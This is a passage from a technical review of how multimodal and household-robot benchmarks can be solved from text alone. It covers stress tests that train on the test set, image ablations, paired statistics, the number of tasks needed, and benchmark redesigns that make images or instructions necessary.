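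In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a chest X-ray benchmark. They trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the benchmark's public training questions, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Testing a model without images or this training would have greatly underestimated how well a model could score from the text alone.

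The prompt also affects the result of a test without images. Across six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing and the prompt didn't say so. A model told to guess without an image did markedly worse. Designers should publish scores for both prompts.

Researchers also need to check the software's logs to confirm that the images were present or absent as intended, because an agent's own account is unreliable. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

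### Training on the test set

A designer can estimate how much more a trained model would get from the text. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Remove the images and keep the questions and answer options.
2. Divide the questions into k groups, or folds, usually five.
3. Train a text-only model on all the folds but one, with the correct answers, and test it on the remaining fold.
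4. Repeat until every fold has been the test fold once. Each question x then has a score s(x) from a model that never trained on it. This is the question's bias score.
5. Average the bias scores to get a score for the whole benchmark.
6. Subtract the same model's score before training, to separate what it learned from the test set from what it already knew.

For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, an open language model, and also ran GPT-4o without training it or giving it images.

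| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | Not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The largest gains came on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which object is closer offer books as an option, and books are the right answer in 60 of them.

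Before training, the model scored 25.5 without visual input on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers chose questions that require images. Both scores are close to chance, so an ordinary blind run would not have distinguished the two benchmarks. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

The procedure can miss shortcuts, as it did with MMMU, a set of questions that demand specialist knowledge. Training on MMMU's text gave no improvement, yet GPT-4o answered more than half the multiple-choice questions without images, presumably from knowledge it already had. Designers therefore need to test a strong model without images, as well as the trained one.

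Benchmark designers can also use bias scores to choose which questions to rewrite or drop. To test this, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench and measured how far a video model's score with images exceeded its score without them. Removing questions at random left this gap at about 12 points. Removing those with high bias scores within each question type widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, and using handwritten filters widened it to 16.7. Bias scores evidently helped find some of the questions worth removing, but they worked less well than filters written by people who had studied the answer patterns.

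The result also depends on which model is trained. A random forest, a simpler model that uses hand-written features, selected largely different questions for removal. A stronger model might find patterns that the tested model missed, so a small gain is another lower bound.

### Adapting the procedure to household tasks

A household task has no single correct answer, and the text an agent receives depends on its earlier actions, so the trained model must be an agent that acts in the simulator. Designers could train it on the text of successful attempts at the tasks in four of five folds, including the action lists and feedback, and then run it several times on each task in the fifth. A task's bias score would be the share of these runs that succeed.

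All the tasks in one room should go in the same fold. Otherwise the agent could learn where the cups are in one task and use that in another. When Brown and colleagues grouped VSI-Bench's questions by scene, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, so some of its success had come from patterns specific to each scene. They recommend reporting scores for both random and grouped folds. ALFWorld's 134 games in new rooms take place in at most four rooms, so grouping them by room allows at most four folds.

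Training can also raise a score merely by teaching the model the required format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the score expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have increased the apparent gain from training from 13.1 points to 18.4. An untrained ALFWorld agent could fail because it doesn't know the exact wording of the commands, so a fair comparison would first teach both agents the commands on unrelated tasks.

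A harder problem is that AsgardBench has only 108 tasks, compared with VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. That leaves about 86 tasks for training in each round, and an agent might learn little from so few even if a shortcut exists. Designers who can generate more tasks could train on those, but they might then miss patterns specific to the test set. Choi and colleagues did something similar when they trained a planner on ALFRED's separate training tasks without images or feedback, which more than quadrupled its success rate.

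### Blank, degraded and mismatched images

The tests so far measure what an agent can do without images. Designers can also alter the images to find out which parts affect the agent's choices.

The simplest change is to make the image blank, which is useful for models that require an image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that accept text alone received no image, and the others received a plain gray one. Accuracy was 49% to 60% without the real images and 57% to 94% with them. A blank image might confuse a model in ways that a missing image doesn't, so designers can check that the two give similar scores on models that accept both.

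In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether an object was in a picture. The models scored 94% to 98% with the original images and 50% to 57% with none, where chance is 50%. They still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of each picture blacked out, so they needed some visual information, but often not much.

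To test whether the models relied on the object in question, Lan and colleagues altered only that object in pictures where the correct answer was "yes":

| Change to the picture | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% |
| Object's exact shape blacked out | 67% to 94% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44% to 84% |
| Object replaced by an unrelated one | 27% to 63% (six models) |

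Blacking out an object's exact shape leaves a silhouette that can reveal what the object is, so covering it with a rectangle is a better test. Replacing the object is better still, because the correct answer becomes "no" and the picture has no blank area. Every model still answered "yes" in at least a quarter of the replacement cases, perhaps because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object.

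A model can also become less certain without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this with the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no).

If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 60%, the margin drops from 4.6 to 0.4, but the answer stays the same, so accuracy alone would not show the drop.

The replacement test suits household simulators because designers can change an object's state and render the scene again. They could stop an attempt just before the agent decides whether to wash a mug, replace the clean mug in the image with a dirty one, and leave the text as it was. An agent that uses the image should become more likely to wash the mug. This is the visual counterpart of Chen and Chen's edits to ALFWorld's text. The replacement test covers single decisions, so it can't show how much the images contribute to finishing whole tasks.

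Results are harder to interpret when a test gives the agent images from the wrong room. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models rated how concrete words are and how easily they bring an image to mind. Pairing the words with the wrong photographs generally caused larger errors than giving no image or a white one. If an agent does worse with wrong images than with none, the wrong images have misled or distracted it, but this doesn't prove that the right ones would help.

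A changed answer also doesn't prove that a model used what the image showed. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) first asked 13 models to label phrases as literal or figurative from the sentence alone. Adding an image that matched the phrase's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. Designers should therefore check whether an agent's action changes in the right direction, not just whether it changes.

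Altered images can also expose shortcuts that involve vision, which a text-only run can't detect. *Agent-ScanKit* (2025) tested agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots. One agent chose the right type of action 81.3% of the time when the object it needed was masked in the screenshots, compared with 39.7% when it had neither screenshots nor step-by-step instructions. The study attributes the agent's accuracy with masked screenshots to memory of the screen as a whole. A household agent could similarly recognize a familiar kitchen and recall what to do there without looking at the mug it needs.

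### Repeating the ablation at each level of feedback

An image ablation at a single level of feedback can miss a shortcut or exaggerate it, as AsgardBench's results for Qwen show. Designers should therefore run the agent with and without images under every kind of feedback the benchmark allows. If I is the success rate with images and T the rate without, the quantity of interest is

(I − T with a bare signal) − (I − T with reasons for failure).

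A clearly positive result means that the reasons make the images less necessary, but it doesn't show which facts in the messages have this effect. Emptied observations, decoy actions and scripted solvers can help trace the shortcut to a particular part of the text.

This comparison combines four success rates, so it is less precise than a single gap. If the two gaps vary independently and by similar amounts, detecting an effect of a given size takes twice as many tasks.

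### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

Even a simple image ablation can mislead if the sample is small. Running both agents on identical tasks helps, because some tasks are hard for both. Let b be the number of tasks the agent completes only with images, c the number it completes only without them, and n the total. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

95% margin = 1.96 × √[((b + c)/n − gap²) / n].

If an agent completes 40 of 300 tasks only with images and 25 only without them, the gap is 5 points with a margin of error of 5.2 points, which doesn't quite rule out a gap of zero. Treating the two runs as independent would give a margin of about 8 points if the success rates were near one half. Readers can't work out these two counts from the success rates alone, so designers need to publish the result of every task in both runs.

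*Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research questions online, tested the same model on every question with and without the image. A score for intermediate steps was 12.4 points higher with images (95% interval of 6.9 to 18.3). Final answers were correct 7.8% of the time with images and 3.9% without. When success is this rare, credit for partial progress can reveal an effect that the success rate would hide.

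### How many tasks a five-point gap requires

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The term ω² measures how much the true gap varies from task to task. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts.

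With one attempt per task, the second bracket is the total variance of the paired difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that this variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For a success rate of one half it is 0.25, so a five-point gap requires

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785 tasks.

Without pairing, the variance would double and the designer would need about 1,570. Wang's rule comes from comparisons between different models, so the designer should run a small pilot to estimate the variance for the same agent with and without images.

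Showing that images make no difference takes even more evidence. If the true gap is zero, the designer needs about 1,050 tasks for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies within 5 points of zero. Failing to find a gap on 100 tasks is much weaker evidence that images make no difference.

### Repeated runs and shared rooms

Repeating each task reduces the effect of variation between attempts, which can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The highest and lowest scores of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's output. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, because doing so changes the model's behavior.

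The next table gives the smallest gap that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time. It assumes a total variance of 0.25, with 0.10 from differences between tasks and 0.15 from differences between attempts. This split is invented, but it agrees with Wang's finding that differences between attempts usually account for more of the variance.

| Tasks | One attempt per task | Five attempts per task |
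|---|---|---|
| 108 (AsgardBench) | 13.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 134 (ALFWorld, new rooms) | 12.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 300 (EB-ALFRED) | 8.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 600 (EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat) | 5.7 points | 4.1 points |

Under these assumptions, detecting a five-point gap would take about 410 tasks with five attempts each, instead of 785 with one. The two agents would then make about 4,100 attempts in total instead of 1,570, so repeating tasks saves design work but takes more computing time.

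*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. More runs can't reduce the variation between tasks, however, so the result could still depend on which tasks the benchmark includes.

Tasks that share a room are not fully independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large. ALFWorld's 134 games may therefore be much less informative than 134 games in separate rooms.

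Testing many groups of tasks also produces false positives. *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired comparisons, includes a correction for them. Its developers applied it to a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

### What to publish with the success rate

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid task as one that an agent can solve if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A text-only shortcut violates the "only if" because it lets an agent solve the task without that ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had invalid tasks and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results.

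τ-bench tests customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, more than an agent that used GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and the correct outcome was to change nothing. Running an agent that does nothing on a household benchmark would reveal tasks whose goals are already met at the start.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask designers to report statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the scores, and the results of trivial agents and of baselines that don't use AI. Separate scores for different groups of tasks are also useful when a benchmark is supposed to require sight. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), which tests agents that control household devices, separates rooms with one device of the requested type from rooms with several. Agents could often identify the type of device from language alone, but they usually needed images or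 sound to pick the right one among several.

The scores below would let a reader judge how far a high success rate depends on sight.

| Score to publish | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Success without images, with the other text unchanged | How much an untrained agent can do from text |
| Success of a text-only agent trained on other folds | How much more an agent can learn from the benchmark's patterns |
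| Success with written descriptions in place of images | Whether the images are redundant or the agent sees badly |
| Success with and without images at each level of feedback | Whether failure messages replace images |
| Change in the agent's next action when the image changes | Whether the agent uses what the image shows |
| Success of a fixed script and of an agent that does nothing | How many tasks need no AI model at all |
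| Paired gap with its 95% interval, and the numbers of tasks, attempts and rooms | How large a difference the test could have missed |
| Paired gap for each group of tasks | Whether the average hides tasks that need images |

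## Benchmark designs that make images necessary

Once designers know how text-only agents succeed on a benchmark, they can change the tasks, commands or feedback so that the correct action for the same text depends on the image.

### The ceiling for an agent without images

Suppose an agent must put a mug where it belongs, which is the cabinet if the mug is clean and the sink if it is dirty. Half the mugs are dirty, the text is identical in both cases, and the first placement is final. A text-only agent can't tell the cases apart, so it chooses the sink with the same probability p in both and otherwise chooses the cabinet. Its success rate is

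½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

Better reasoning or more household knowledge can't raise this figure, whereas an agent that can see the dirt can succeed every time.

The success rate a text-only agent can reach depends on how evenly designers balance the cases. If 80% of the mugs are dirty, an agent that always chooses the sink succeeds 80% of the time. Requiring several independent decisions in one task lowers the maximum. With three mugs, each equally likely to be clean or dirty, it is (½)³, or 12.5%. Tasks that don't need images raise the average, so if half of a benchmark's tasks involve one such mug and the text is enough for the rest, a text-only agent can score 75%.

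Feedback and spare steps also raise the highest success rate a text-only agent can reach, because they let it try again. With K equally likely alternatives and m attempts, an agent that learns only whether each attempt worked succeeds with probability m/K. If the first failure produces a message that gives the right answer, the second attempt always works.

| Equally likely alternatives | One attempt | Two attempts, success/failure signal | Two attempts, message gives the answer |
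|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |

A task with only two alternatives doesn't prevent text-only shortcuts if the agent can recover from a mistake. If the benchmark ends the attempt as soon as the goals are met, the agent doesn't even need feedback that its first choice was wrong, because it can put a mug in the sink and then move it to the cabinet.

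Different images also have to require conflicting actions. If the goal is only to put a clean mug in the cabinet, a text-only agent can succeed by washing every mug, which AsgardBench's step limits sometimes allow.

Designers can further lower the highest score a text-only agent can reach by scoring tasks in pairs. The two versions in a pair have the same text but different images that require different choices, and the agent gets credit only if it succeeds on both. When the first choice is final, a text-only agent that always makes the same choice scores zero. One that picks between the two choices at random, with probabilities p and 1 − p, scores p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 25%. An agent that uses the images and gets each version right 90% of the time would score about 81%.

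*SCOPER* already has 180 pairs that could be scored this way. Each pair is the same task with and without a mishap, such as the robot dropping an object or a container closing again. The text never reports the mishap, so the agent has to notice it in the images. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.8% of these tasks without the mishap and 59.6% with it.

### Robots that don't need the instruction

The reverse problem exists in robot manipulation, where a model may not need its instructions because the scene already reveals the task. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks from 2023, tests *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its four main test suites have ten tasks each.

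*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard models of this kind trained on LIBERO, one with instructions and one without.

| LIBERO suite | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with a single task, so a model can select the right task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, several tasks share a scene, and only the instruction determines whether, for example, a bowl goes in the drawer or on the stove. If all ten tasks started from the same scene, a model that always attempted one of them would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the tested model scored.

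The Goal suite shows that a single design decision can completely remove a shortcut. The robot, simulator and kind of task stayed much the same, but the model could no longer infer the task from the scene.

Lian and colleagues explain the result with a bound from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and training gives the model no reason to use the instruction.

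For household benchmarks, the corresponding bound is

I(v; a\* | w) ≤ H(a\* | w),

where a\* is the correct action and w is the text. The right side is the uncertainty about the correct action that remains after reading the text. In the mug example it is one bit. New wallpaper or a new kitchen makes the images more varied but leaves this quantity at zero if the same plan still works.

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle by requiring every scene to offer at least two goals that the robot could physically achieve, exactly one of which matches the instruction. In one type of task, the robot must pick up a named object from among six objects of different kinds.

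In a further test, 100 scenes stayed fixed and only the instruction changed. The robot model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, reached the named object in 74% of the scenes. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, it reached that one in 72%, so it was clearly using the instruction to choose. But with an empty instruction, it still reached for some object every time and lifted one in 64% of the scenes. If each scene had contained only one object, those lifts would have looked like successes.

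### Changing objects, positions and tasks

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repaired LIBERO by making five kinds of change to its test tasks, which had been almost identical to the training tasks. The table shows success rates for π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open model, averaged over the four suites' published scores.

| Change to the test | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
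| Objects have a different color, size or appearance | 93% | 96% |
| Instruction has different wording but the same meaning | 97% | 96% |
| Background is different | 68% | 53% |
| Objects are in different positions | 0% | 21% |
| Task is different | 0% | 1% |

The first two changes barely affected the scores, because the movements that worked in training still worked. High scores under these changes are therefore weak evidence of understanding. In one of Zhou and colleagues' demonstrations, a model asked to put salad dressing in a basket made the same movements when the instruction was "xxx", and again when alphabet soup replaced the dressing.

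Moving the objects or changing the task required the model to move differently, and its success rate fell sharply. Changing the background mostly left the correct movements the same but still lowered the scores, so a lower score after a change may only mean that the model is fragile.

Some of the collapse also came from faults in the repaired benchmark. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that the usual software takes the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A model may therefore fail because it received the old instruction but was judged on the new goal. They cite a rerun, reported in an online discussion, in which π0.5 succeeded on 4% of the changed tasks with the old instructions and 26% with the new ones. They can't tell which instructions the models on the public leaderboard received.

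An additional test that moves the target object by up to 35 centimeters also included impossible tasks. At the largest distance in one direction, the object started out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. In the other direction, the basket was no longer on the table in four. Designers who automatically rearrange scenes need to check that each new version is solvable.

The repaired benchmark is hard, but Singh and Kanjilal's own model, RageVLA, succeeded on 59% of the tasks with moved objects and 52% of the changed tasks. They trained it on demonstrations in which they had moved the objects at random, and it uses a detector to locate objects in the camera image. To check that RageVLA relied on the detected positions, they shuffled those positions among the objects without changing the images. Its success rate in the original Object scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

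A model can locate a moved object and still fail to reach it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved target objects from their training positions and recorded where six models first closed the gripper. Five almost always closed it at the training position. π0.5 usually did too, although the object's name still directed the model's attention to the right part of the image. When the researchers strengthened the influence of this visual information and weakened that of the direct instruction input, success on the Object suite with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. π0.5 had located many of the objects but followed a memorized movement anyway. The original scenes didn't reveal this because the memorized movement also led to the object.

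### Repairs for household benchmarks

The table matches the shortcuts in household benchmarks with changes that would close or narrow them.

| Shortcut | Change |
|---|---|
| A familiar routine works in every kitchen | Vary the state of the objects so that the same instruction requires conflicting actions |
| Worked examples show the plan for the current task | Include examples of each possible outcome, such as a clean mug and a dirty one |
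| A "find" command locates the object | Require the agent to search, or to point to the object in an image |
| The action list reveals what is nearby | Use the same list at every step, including actions that are currently impossible |
| Objects are in predictable places | Choose at random among several plausible places |
| Failure messages describe the scene | Report only what the robot's own sensors could detect |
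| The agent can try every alternative | Allow fewer wrong choices than there are alternatives |

These changes depend on each other. Placing objects at random achieves little if a "find" command still takes the agent to the object. Hiding objects in closed containers also achieves little because the agent can't see inside, so objects should be placed at random only in places the agent can see into.

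Object locations should be plausible. If apples are as likely to be in the bathtub as on the counter, knowing where people usually keep apples becomes useless, although it would help a real robot. Varying the apple's location among the counter, the table and an open shelf keeps that knowledge useful without revealing where the apple is.

A fixed action list, or one with decoys, still lets an agent name an object it hasn't recognized. *SCOPER* has a stricter mode, in which the agent must point to the object in one of its own images and can't use a command to search for it by name. The agent gets three times as many steps to make up for the extra searching. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 42.1% to 36.6% in this mode, and all nine other models also did worse. People did equally well in both modes, so the stricter one is not unreasonably hard. Pointing matters most when a room has several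 objects of the same kind, and Astra's success rate fell by 8.9 points on those tasks.

Designers who limit failed attempts have to distinguish wrong choices from bad luck. If a robot picks the right mug and the mug slips, trying again is sensible, but a strict limit would penalize the robot for it. *SCOPER* addresses this by adding the steps needed for recovery to the step budget of each task with a planned failure. Designers could also limit only attempts on the wrong object.

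### NativeEmbodied and its results

NativeEmbodied, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, removes most of the helpful text at once. The agent receives only the instruction, its action history and first-person images, with no "find" command or list of the objects in the room. Peng and colleagues tested 15 models, and the table shows the success rates of six. The last column comes from a separate set of tasks meant to test planning, in which the agent also handles objects but can use ready-made navigation commands.

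| Model | Answering questions about a room | Finding an object and centering it in view | Moving an object | Planning, with navigation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52.4% | 34.6% | 38.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.9% | 4.6% | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.8% | 2.6% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 0.7% | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.0% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 37.8% |
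| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.2% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |

o3 had the highest score of all 15 models in every column. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores say little about what current agents can do.

Peng and colleagues didn't run the models without images. A text-only agent is unlikely to do well at finding and moving objects, because the text doesn't give their locations. The questions are more vulnerable to text-only shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed every task in the next two columns but still answered a quarter of the questions correctly. Some questions ask the agent to count objects or choose from a list, so guessing could account for much of that score.

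### From a fixed graph to continuous space

Designers of navigation benchmarks made a similar fix in 2020. In the original task, an agent followed written directions through photographed homes by jumping between connected points on a fixed graph, with about 117 points per home. The agent could never hit a wall, always had its exact position, and reached its destination in four to six jumps.

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the routes into 3D models of the same homes. Each action moved the agent forward 25 centimeters or turned it 15 degrees, and an average route took about 56 actions. On the graph, an agent that picked a random direction and kept going had reached the goal 16.3% of the time. A similar agent in continuous space succeeded about 3% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the graph evidently made navigation easier.

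The team also trained versions of their basic agent with different inputs. These are the success rates in new homes:

| Input | Success |
|---|---|
| Directions, color images and depth images | 20% |
| Directions and depth images | 17% |
| Color and depth images, no directions | 17% |
| Directions only | 0% |

Without any visual input, the agent never succeeded, so the repair removed the text-only shortcut for this agent. But removing the color images lowered its score by only three points. Depth images show how far away the walls and furniture are, and the agent apparently used them mainly to avoid getting stuck. It made little use of the directions either. A benchmark can make images necessary for moving around without testing whether the agent recognizes the things the instruction mentions.

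Household benchmarks with low-level actions carry the same risk. If an agent needs images only to avoid bumping into the counter, a large gap between its scores with and without images doesn't show that it can tell a clean mug from a dirty one. Swapping the mug in the image, as in the replacement test, can check this.

### What the repairs cost

Some states are hard or impossible to see in a simulator. The 50% ceiling applies to any agent whose input is the same in both cases, including an agent with images. If a running toaster looks exactly like one that is off, the agent can only guess on a task that depends on the difference. Human trials can reveal such tasks. In the trials for *SCOPER*, people failed 78 of 1,740 attempts, and none of these failures was due to an unclear instruction or success condition. Human trials take time, and designers may have to drop realistic tasks because the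 simulator draws them badly.

Requiring models to handle low-level control can hide differences in their planning ability. On NativeEmbodied, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well at moving objects when they had to control their own movements. With navigation supplied, GPT-4o scored ten points higher on the planning tasks, even though the step limit was 20 instead of 30.

*EmbodiedLab* (2026), in which robot agents carry out scientific experiments, separates these abilities by taking over parts of the task. When tools performed every operation and a handout supplied the method, the agents only had to read the results, and the three tested succeeded 80%, 70% and 40% of the time. The study concludes that their main weakness was producing the readings through their own actions. High-level commands can therefore be better for testing whether an agent interprets a scene correctly,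 as long as they don't identify the objects for it.

Krantz and colleagues' repair also had practical drawbacks. Only 77% of the original routes worked in the 3D models, because some passed through holes in the reconstruction or through furniture that had moved between photographs. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to the directions. The team's best agent reached the goal in 32% of attempts in new homes.

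Whether reduced feedback is realistic depends on what designers remove. *SCOPER* withholds the reasons for failure, arguing that the low-level control models in real robots rarely report them. This is a fair argument for leaving out messages about the scene, but the benchmark also hides whether the simulator rejected a command, which a real controller could usually report.

This choice may have made some agents look more confused than they would on a real robot. About a third of failed attempts included at least three identical commands in a row. When the researchers told the agents whether each action had worked, the share fell only to between 22% and 26%.

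Developers can overfit their models to a repaired benchmark, just as they did to the original. LIBERO-PRO's position test swaps objects between fixed places, and its files are public, so a model could memorize the new layouts too. Singh and Kanjilal avoided this by generating their training scenes without the benchmark's files, but leaderboard organizers can't easily verify that every team did the same.

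Generating new test scenes makes memorization harder. In *EmbodiedLab*, every reset creates a new instance of the experiment. But the scenes may still follow a few patterns. The 870 tasks in *SCOPER* come from 35 basic templates that its development tasks also use, so the benchmark tests new instances of familiar tasks. New scenes also make scores harder to compare over time, unless designers rerun older agents on them.

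A fixed household test set can bring back the text-only shortcut even if its images are informative. Suppose each kitchen has a slightly different list of objects, and its mug is either always clean or always dirty. An agent that has seen the test before can recognize a kitchen from the list and recall whether the mug needs washing. This works even if half the mugs in the benchmark are dirty, because the text identifies which ones. Designers can prevent the shortcut by giving each kitchen a clean version and a dirty version with the same text. The agent then needs the image to tell which version it is in, even if it has memorized both.
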